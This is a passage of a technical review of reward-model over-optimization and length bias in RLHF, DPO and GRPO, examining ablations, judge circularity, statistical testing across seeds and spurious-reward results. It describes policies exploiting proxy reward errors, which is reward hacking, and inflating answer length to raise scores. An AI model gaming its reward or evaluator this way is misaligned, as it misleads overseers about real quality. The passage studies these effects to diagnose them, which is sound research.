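Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also update the reward model without new human labels. They feed it the policy's current hidden states and train it on pairs of the answers it scored highest and lowest. They report a 6.3% higher win rate on summaries. Since the labels come from the reward model, the method adds no new information about which answers people prefer. It could help by tracking the policy's drift, but it also gives the reward model extra inputs and trainable parts.

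Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers would test drift more directly, and a gold model can provide them at little expense. Gao and colleagues derived that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that their RL formula keeps the same coefficients in every round and that the distances add up. With $b = 0.5$, $d = 4$ and four rounds, the increase is 2.8. They left the prediction for others to test.

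### Large errors close to the starting model

The drift explanation implies that a policy is safe while it stays near its starting point. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that whether this is true depends on where the proxy's errors are, and shows it with an artificial model that can give only five answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
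|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The expected true reward under best-of-n follows exactly from these numbers:

| Samples | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
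| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, quality follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Under proxy B, two samples are enough to reduce quality by over 40% from its starting level, at a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats.

A tight KL limit still keeps the gap between proxy and true reward from growing quickly, though it can't remove errors that are already there. Wahi notes that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $W$, moving the policy by a KL divergence of $K$ can change the average gap by at most $W\sqrt{K/2}$. For proxy B and two samples, the bound is 0.27 and the actual change is 0.23.

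The numbers in this calculation are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often real reward models behave like proxy B. Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose at first, which means errors near the start can't have dominated on average. They could still have dominated on some prompts, where quality may have fallen from the beginning even as the average rose.

### When the judge is also a model

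The gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the worse answer counted as an improvement in the experiment.

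Such mistakes matter most when the proxy shares them. The gold model and the proxies in the original study all used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues mention that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not apply to people. A policy that exploits a shared error gains both gold and proxy reward, so the exploit looks like progress in the experiment. Gao and colleagues also point out that raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that a simulation without raters does not capture this kind of over-optimization at all.

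Later studies used proxy and gold models that had less in common. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in gold score with Pythia proxies and a gold model from another project, and Aouad and colleagues paired Qwen proxies with a Llama-based gold model. The inverted U is therefore not limited to GPT-3 reward models. However, models from different families may still make the same errors if they learned from similar text or similar human ratings.

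Raychev and colleagues examined the problem in their own results. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on its verdicts to serve as proxy judges. Some proxy judges gave their verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. In seven of eight settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained with the immediate judges than to those trained with the reasoning judges.

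But the gold judge also gave immediate verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. The researchers asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the two kinds of policy on 80 pairs of stories. It chose the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 pairs. The plausible range for its rate of choosing that policy is 42% to 63%, which is too wide to show whether it preferred either kind.

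High gold ratings also did not reflect repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line, which any reader of several stories would notice. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalize repetition across hundreds of them.

Drift may also affect the gold judge, which was trained on stories by people but had to rate stories by an increasingly unusual policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges might revert to their original models' preferences on such text. They propose comparing the gold judge with the model it was fine-tuned from, using human stories and policy outputs from early and late in training. Growing agreement between the two models across these sets would support the suspicion, but it wouldn't show which stories people prefer.

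Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial chat model, and their method still beat PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%, so their result is less likely to depend on one particular judge. But GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the outcome, so the same circularity remains.

In each of these experiments, models produced the reported scores for the optimized policies. Coste and colleagues called the evidence of over-optimization from earlier projects with human feedback anecdotal, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to test. Researchers could check the results with people without repeating a whole study, by having raters compare answers from the checkpoint where gold reward peaks with answers from much earlier and much later ones. This would take a few thousand judgements.

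### Which explanations the experiments separate

Over-optimization can occur without reinforcement learning or label noise, two of its suspected causes. Best-of-n sampling produces it without any reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models failed even though their labels contained no noise. Noise does worsen over-optimization, as do errors specific to a single reward model. The best evidence for the effect of these model-specific errors comes from the ensemble experiments, where penalizing disagreement between reward models removed over-optimization under best-of-n and reduced it under PPO.

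Drift and heavy-tailed errors are still hard to tell apart. An answer that turns up once in 60,000 samples is unlike nearly everything in the proxy's training data, and it is also where an extreme error would show up. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have the gold model label many new answers from an over-optimized policy and train a new proxy on them. If drift was the main cause, further optimization against the new proxy should improve quality substantially before it falls again. If rare, extreme errors were the main cause, a wide search should soon find new ones, even among answers typical of that policy.

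This method cannot detect errors that all reward models share, however many proxies a team trains, because the gold model may make the same errors. Testing for them requires human raters, or tasks such as arithmetic where a program can check the answer.

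## Ablations: what makes trained models write longer answers

Researchers can measure the length of a model's answers more reliably than their quality, because counting tokens requires no judge. This makes length bias a good subject for ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a training recipe, keep the rest fixed and compare the resulting models. If training adds 130 tokens to the average answer with a component and 20 without it, the component accounts for 110 of the 130 added tokens in that recipe.

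This inference requires that nothing else changed and that the recipe contained no substitute for the missing component. Both conditions often fail.

### How an ablation can mislead

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of substitution in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. The researchers used GRPO to train one copy on both correct and incorrect answers, as usual, a second on only the correct answers, and a third on only the incorrect ones. They tested all three on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

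| Answers used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8% |
| Correct and incorrect | 36.4% |
| Incorrect only | 35.0% |
| Correct only | 34.0% |

Leaving out the correct answers reduced the 7.6-point gain by 1.4 points, and leaving out the incorrect ones reduced it by 2.3. These losses add up to only about half of the gain, even though the model had nothing else to train on, because either kind alone produced at least two thirds of it. An ablation of the full recipe understates the effect of any component that another one can replace. Whether one kind of answer can replace the other depends on the model. A version with seven billion parameters got worse when it trained on correct answers only, falling from 55.3% to 49.2%.

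Components can also interact, so removing the same one can have different effects in different recipes. In one case, covered in the discussion of GRPO below, removing a term from the loss shortens some answers under one algorithm and lengthens answers under another.

Finally, removing a component often changes how far training moves the model. Dropping a term from the loss usually makes the gradient larger or smaller, much as changing the learning rate would. If the ablated model moves less from its starting point, its answers may be shorter for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing models at equal KL divergence from the starting model or at equal reward, as well as after the same number of steps.

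### Reward models that score length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran the broadest set of length ablations on classic RLHF. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack Exchange has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues whose worse answers came from a model prompted to be unhelpful. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

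To measure how much of the reward gain came from longer answers, researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards within each bin before and after PPO. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. A policy that goes from 20% long answers to 80% raises its average reward by 0.6 without improving within either bin. In the real runs, improvement within bins made up 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from writing longer answers.

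The figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. In a second run with three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to come with it, such as extra facts.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

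$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer half that long scores 0.5. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. For ordinary PPO, with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

A reward for length is therefore enough to produce the measured improvement, but the extra words can't fully explain it. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy wrote only 118 tokens on average, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetition, so that the policy reached the target length with more descriptive writing instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. Ordinary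 PPO may have reached a similar win rate in a different way.

Next they modified the optimizer. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but it also cut the gain in reward from 0.70 to 0.39. Much of the drop in length may therefore come from the policy having learned less overall, rather than from a specific effect of the penalty on length. On RLCD, the same change made answers slightly longer, at 97 tokens. Other interventions discarded long answers, subtracted a length penalty or rescaled the reward. Some stopped PPO from raising the reward at all, and every run that did train still ended with longer answers than the SFT model's.

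Changing the reward model's training data had larger but less consistent effects. "Balancing" discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same margins. "Random pairing" added pairs in which an answer to the prompt was preferred over an answer to a different prompt.

| Dataset | Reward model's training data | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Tokens per answer after PPO |
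|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 |
| | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | Not reported |
| | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 |
| Stack Exchange | Original | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 |
| | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 |
| | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 |
| RLCD | Original | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 |
| | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 |
| | Random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 |

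The first section proposed balancing the data to test whether a reward model favours length only because its data are unbalanced. Balancing eliminated the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, as expected if the imbalance was responsible, but barely changed it on RLCD. Length may be so easy to learn that the reward model came to favour it even with balanced data, but the correlation would also persist if the more helpful answers in RLCD were simply longer.

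The clearest result came from balanced Stack Exchange data. The policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before PPO, and simulated judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The optimizer was unchanged, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends at least partly on the reward model.

Random pairing weakened the correlation between reward and answer length on Stack Exchange and RLCD, but it didn't shorten the policy's answers. A weak correlation may be enough to make a policy wordy if adding words is still the easiest way to raise the score. Whatever the reason, a reward model's correlation with length is a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers will become.

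Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described the same problem with a causal diagram in *Loose lips sink ships*. In the diagram, an answer's score depends on its content and its length. Length is a confounder because raters favour long answers or because length and content share a cause. A reward model trained on such scores can't easily separate the effects of length and content.

Their remedy is to train two reward models together and combine the scores. The main model is large. The other is small, has a higher learning rate and has random noise added to its input, which should limit it to crude features such as length. Once the small model accounts for those features, the main model gains little by learning them too. The researchers then discard the small model and run PPO with the main one alone. When they trained Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, this way, its answers grew 14% longer,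 compared with 34% with an ordinary reward model and 33% with the small model alone.

The small model probably captured more than length. When the researchers tried versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7% and stayed within a point of the main model's. Judging by length alone shouldn't require a larger model, so the "bias-only" model was evidently learning about content too. The experiment shows that some of what the small model learned lengthens answers, which is a weaker conclusion than Shen and colleagues drew.

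### The implicit reward in DPO

Models trained with DPO become wordy too, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The preferred answers in the two datasets were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected answers.

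To find the source of the excess length, they used the reward that DPO's derivation assigns to every policy, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' own answers. They concluded that DPO's length bias arises outside the training distribution, just as a reward model makes errors on unfamiliar answers.

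However, some of that correlation would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. When the policy wrote the answer, the expected value of each term, given the preceding text, is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If the terms average 0.005, a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of about 0.5 and a 200-token answer about 1.0. Other people or models wrote the answers in the training data, so the terms for those answers can be negative and the total need not grow with length. The same contrast could therefore arise without any preference for length. Measuring the correlation in a model that had received only more supervised training, and had not become wordier, would give a baseline.

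Park and colleagues also added a length penalty $\alpha|y|$ to the RLHF objective. Following DPO's derivation from there changes the loss for each pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The new term works like a separate learning rate for each pair. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73.

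The penalty brought lengths close to those of the SFT model. In one comparison on the HH data, it also kept the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to less than 40% of ordinary DPO's, so the shorter answers might again have come from the policy moving less. Runs with different values of $\beta$ are evidence against this explanation. Penalized policies trained with a small $\beta$ moved further from the reference model than ordinary DPO did at $\beta = 0.5$, but their answers were just as short. A GPT-4 judge also preferred their answers more often, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

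A policy can evidently change a lot without becoming wordy. But the length penalty's success doesn't establish what caused the wordiness, because penalizing length directly would shorten answers whatever the cause.

### Adding up tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute the longer answers to DPO's summation over tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both answers of a pair. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, DPO computes a difference of $2\beta$ in favour of the preferred answer, although neither has gained more per token. If the lengths are swapped, the difference is $-2\beta$. According to Lu and colleagues, DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and underestimates that of short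 ones, and pairs with long preferred answers contribute more to training.

The last step of this argument is uncertain. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as the difference $\Delta$ grows, so an overestimated pair gets less weight. But a longer answer adds more tokens to the gradient. At the first step every pair has the same weight, so long answers dominate. After that the two effects oppose each other, and experiments are needed to determine whether together they make a policy wordier.

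Their method, SamPO, draws a random sample of tokens from the longer answer so that both sums have the same number of terms. They tested it with Tulu2-13B on two UltraFeedback subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, which was 49.7 before training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
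|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Varying both the data and the sum reveals an interaction between them. Equalizing the number of tokens made almost no difference when preferred answers were longer, but raised the score by nine points when they were shorter. Even then, SamPO only prevented damage, leaving the model's benchmark score where it was before training.

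Those scores measure quality, and SamPO's effect on length was mixed. On the full dataset, DPO lengthened Tulu2's answers from 262 tokens to 372, and SamPO lengthened them to 339. With Pythia models, SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on the HH dialogues (113 tokens against 250) but longer on Reddit summaries (70 against 54).

Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens and multiplying by the pair's mean length, which also removes the imbalance. Tulu2 then wrote 283 tokens, so this version eliminated about four fifths of the increase in length, compared with less than a third for SamPO. If the unequal sums were the only thing either version changed, the two should have had about the same effect. But they also differ in which tokens they train on. In a pair with 300 and 100 tokens, SamPO ignores two thirds of the longer answer at each step, while averaging keeps all of that answer's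 tokens and gives them less weight. The share of the increase attributed to summing therefore depends on how researchers remove the imbalance.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

Answers grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. A program checked its answers to maths problems, so no rater or reward model could have favoured long ones. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth to the loss function, though many researchers had taken it as a sign of developing reasoning.

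GRPO gives each answer a normalized score, applies it to every token and divides by the number of tokens. A penalty of 1 on a wrong answer becomes 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens and 0.001 per token if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A reward of 1 on a correct answer is divided the same way, so training reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

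The two tendencies can cancel, because scores within a group add up to zero. If all the answers in a group have the same length, their scores still add up to zero after being divided by that length, so lengthening them all equally gains nothing. The division should mainly increase the difference in length between correct and incorrect answers.

The ablation roughly supports this explanation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and a version called Dr. GRPO, which divides each answer's loss by a constant instead of by the answer's length. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward began to level off. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar.

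But Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, since it also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are, so dividing by it raises the harder question's weight by about 50% relative to the other's. Hard questions tend to need long answers, so reducing their weight could shorten answers by itself.

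The constant that Dr. GRPO divides by also matters. If answers average 500 tokens and the constant is 3,000, each token's weight falls to about a sixth of what it was under GRPO. An optimizer such as Adam mostly cancels a fixed factor, but under GRPO the factor changes as answers grow. A run that removed only the division by length, and matched the gradient's size throughout, would be better evidence than Dr. GRPO.

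Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the length bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each step, but they report no GRPO ablation to confirm this. Their claim is consistent with Dr. GRPO's results if dividing by answer length affects the length of incorrect answers much more than the average length of all answers.

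They found a larger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), where it shortens answers. Both GRPO and GSPO ignore text whose probability has already changed by more than a set limit in the current round of updates. GRPO applies the limit to single tokens and GSPO to whole answers, so GSPO discards much more text. With the usual limits, GSPO discards more incorrect answers than correct ones, so correct answers dominate the update, and the division by length favours the shortest of them.

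Liu, Yin and colleagues multiplied each answer's loss by its length to cancel the division. The average answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in a Qwen2.5 model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in a larger Qwen3 model. Undoing the same division had shortened incorrect answers under GRPO, so a researcher who had studied only one algorithm would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The choice of training problems can affect answer length more than the loss does. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO on questions about charts and diagrams, and its answers became very short. The answers grew longer when they added harder maths problems and kept the loss the same.

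### Does longer reasoning help?

The rival explanation for longer answers in reasoning models is that they are more often correct, so training reinforces them. Liu, Yin and colleagues hold this view and point out that accuracy rose along with length. On AIME 2024, it went from 11.8% to 14.7% for the Qwen2.5 model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the Qwen3 model. But their change to the loss also restored the influence of long answers on each update. That could improve accuracy through better use of the training data, with longer answers as a by-product.

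Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, reject the view that answers grow longer because longer reasoning works. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. When the model trained only on its own correct answers, the length of its answers stayed roughly constant. When it also trained against its incorrect answers, length grew, mostly in answers that were still wrong. If longer reasoning were growing because it worked, one would expect more of the growth in correct answers.

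The ablation by Samineni and colleagues is good evidence that incorrect answers drive the growth in length. It is weaker evidence that the growth is useless, because including incorrect answers in training raised accuracy on the puzzles from 53.6% to 65.9%. The ablation also removed all the training that made incorrect answers less likely, which is a much bigger change than removing the uneven weighting by length.

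Cutting off a model's long answers tests more directly whether it needs them. Mu and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 28.8% to 19.2% before training and from 36.4% to 32.0% afterwards. Some of that loss may be artificial, because a model cut off just before it states a correct result scores zero. Still, the model clearly used the extra room. GRPO improved accuracy by 12.8 points under the tighter limit, which also applied during training, compared with 7.6 under the looser one, partly because the model learned to finish sooner.

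Mu and colleagues also repeated their training on one kind of answer at a time with Dr. GRPO's loss, and no accuracy score fell by more than two points, so the division by length contributed little to performance in that setting. The growth in length that remains under Dr. GRPO accompanies rising reward and is the part most plausibly explained by useful reasoning.

### Length that carries information

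The same objection applies to ordinary chat answers. An answer about a medicine is longer and better if it lists the medicine's dangerous interactions. The information causes both the extra length and the higher quality, so length isn't a confounder in such cases. A reward model whose scores have no correlation with length would have to undervalue the information.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, and removing it as a cue may have made their reward model less accurate on WebGPT. The model trained on length-balanced data agreed with people on 52.6% of pairs, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees on 55.7%. Balancing also discards training pairs, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Random pairing halved the correlation with length on the same dataset without lowering accuracy, so a good part of the original correlation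 was unnecessary for accuracy.

Lu and colleagues give an example of overcorrection. A Pythia model trained with SimPO, which averages over tokens, wrote only 15 tokens per answer on the HH dialogues. In one dialogue, the preferred answer offered to provide some links, while the SimPO model's answer was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, where the SimPO model's answers averaged 32 tokens and some were ungrammatical, GPT-4 preferred them only 33% of the time. If a judge accepts answers like "Sure!", its win rates can't show whether a remedy has made answers too short. Benchmarks that adjust win rates for length have other problems, which a later section discusses.

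Token counts also can't show whether a reward model favors length or information, since a padded answer and a more informative one may be equally long. Researchers could instead edit the training pairs, adding filler to some answers and deleting facts from others. The filler would raise an answer's score if the model has learned to favor length, and the deletions would lower it if the model has learned to favor information.

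### Suspects that compete

Several of these explanations don't compete, because they apply to different training methods. Raters and reward models can't explain longer answers in a model trained on maths problems that a program grades. In that case, the rival explanations are the division by length and the usefulness of long reasoning, and the difficulty of the problems affects both. The evidence favours a mixture of causes, in which the division mainly lengthens incorrect answers under GRPO.

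DPO sums over tokens without dividing by length, so longer answers could come from unbalanced data, the implicit reward's behaviour on unfamiliar answers, or the sum itself. The last two may be a single explanation, since a sum over tokens can produce the correlation that Park and colleagues measured. Training DPO only on pairs of equal length would separate them, because it would remove both the imbalance in the data and the difference in how many tokens are summed. Any remaining growth in length would have to come from how the policy generalizes beyond its training answers.

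In RLHF with PPO, the reward model is the cause of longer answers with the strongest evidence, which comes from the balanced Stack Exchange data. But those experiments may also have included another possible cause, the division by answer length. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. One of the five was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used. If their version had the same flaw, it was present in all their runs, and they couldn't have detected it with any of their interventions.

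## Repeating results across random seeds, model sizes and model families

Repeating an experiment with other software or another model can reveal a flaw that every original run shares, which an ablation can't. Repetition also shows how much runs of the same method differ by chance, and a new method's lead may be no larger than this difference. Chance enters training through, for example, the order of the data. A program generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so changing the seed gives a new run of the same method.

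### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have published many modified versions of DPO, usually with a diagnosis of what is wrong with the original. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO and 19 variants as part of a study with about 240 training runs. Li started with a Qwen2.5 assistant with 1.5 billion parameters and built preference pairs from its own answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Li then trained the model with each loss on five random seeds and measured its accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

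The table gives DPO and six of the variants.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

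The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would be below the usual limit of 0.05 if it were the only comparison, but Li made 19. If every variant were as good as DPO and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%, chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% or less. Here the limit becomes $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$, and ORPO's p-value is about five times that. Even if all 19 variants were equal to DPO, more than one study in five would produce a result as extreme as ORPO's. Only SimPO passes the corrected test, and it is worse than DPO.

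This doesn't show that the variants are no better. With the spread Li measured, ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, but this can't be right, because the standard error of the difference is more than one point for every variant. Li also estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point. The results include several leads of two to four points that the study could neither confirm nor rule out.

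Showing that two methods perform equally well requires a different test. Yuan (2026) used one in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* to check whether DPO training had damaged a model's abilities. The researcher chooses a tolerance in advance, in this case five points either way, and declares two results equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. When the test is applied to Li's figures, the interval for Hinge runs from −2.7 to +2.9, so Hinge is equivalent to DPO within five points. The interval for ORPO runs from 2.0 to 6.3, so it remains unclear whether ORPO is better.

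Li used default settings for every variant, which may have hurt some of them. With Li's value of $\beta = 0.1$, SimPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers until it exceeds 50 nats per token, compared with 2.4 nats in the ECHO study's SimPO runs. SimPO's poor result may be due to this setting rather than the form of the loss.

### Seeds that changed nothing

In Li's first repeated runs, DPO scored exactly 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters with three different seeds. The program had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so every run used the same examples in the same order. When runs don't vary at all, even a tiny difference between two losses looks perfectly reliable.

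After Li fixed the bug, three new DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below the original figure. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to between 36.9% and 41.1%. The five methods Li retrained kept their order, but readers could not have told from the original results how much the scores could change.

The bug may also affect the comparison of 20 losses. For 12 of them, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which Li attributes to the same shuffling component, but the runs differed in accuracy. If their training was identical, something else caused the variation in accuracy, and the five seeds are not five independent tests of each loss.

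### Larger models and looser scoring

Li also trained models of several sizes with five of the methods. One of these, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring looks for the number anywhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
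| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO moves from last place on the small model to first on the large one, while SFT drops from first to last, so a team that picked the best method on the small model would have picked the worst one for the large model.

The training method changed along with model size. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA for the largest, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights alone. Li tried both methods at three billion parameters and found little difference. This suggests that LoRA did not cause the reversal, though it could still matter more in a larger model. Li also ran the largest model before fixing the seed bug, so each of its figures effectively comes from one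 run, and SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily be chance.

Flexible scoring moves SimPO from first place to fourth. SFT still comes last, so its fall is the more robust finding. The choice of scorer can also determine whether training appears to help or harm a model. For the three-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the strict score from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3%.

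Li also reports that the rankings change on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. But the five methods tested there, all trained on GSM8K, scored within 0.54 points of one another. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so their order is little evidence of which method is better. Li used synthetic preference pairs and a single model family, and the large differences all appeared on one arithmetic benchmark.

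### What a null result says about a diagnosis

Even if Li had shown that all the variants were equivalent to DPO on GSM8K, the diagnoses behind them could still be right. Averaging over tokens, for example, is supposed to stop DPO from favouring long answers. GSM8K checks only the final number, so a variant could halve the length of every answer and get the same score as DPO.

Likelihood displacement can also leave benchmark accuracy unchanged, if the preferred solutions lose probability to other correct solutions. A variant that prevents this shift will then not improve accuracy. A null result counts against a diagnosis only if the fault occurred under plain DPO, the variant removed it, and the diagnosis implied that removing it would raise this score. To check this, researchers have to measure the fault as well as the benchmark score.

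Yuan measured both in a Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters. The loss was a per-token version of DPO with an SFT term, one of the remedies for displacement. It worked as intended. Over eight seeds, the preferred answers kept nearly the same probability, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. But the effect on the model's abilities depended on the task.

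| Task | Change in accuracy | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a financial filing | −0.6 | Yes |
| Writing a structured tool call | −3.5 | No |
| Choosing one of five category labels | −30 | No |

Keeping the preferred answers likely was therefore not enough to protect the model. The damage might have been even worse without the SFT term, but Yuan did not train a version to test this. Strict scoring nearly produced a misleading result in this study as well. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching but 98.8% once the scorer accepted "Item 1" as well as "1".

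### Random rewards that improved Qwen

Changing the model family can overturn an explanation as well as a ranking. The best-known recent case is a puzzling training gain, not one of the four failures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

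| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

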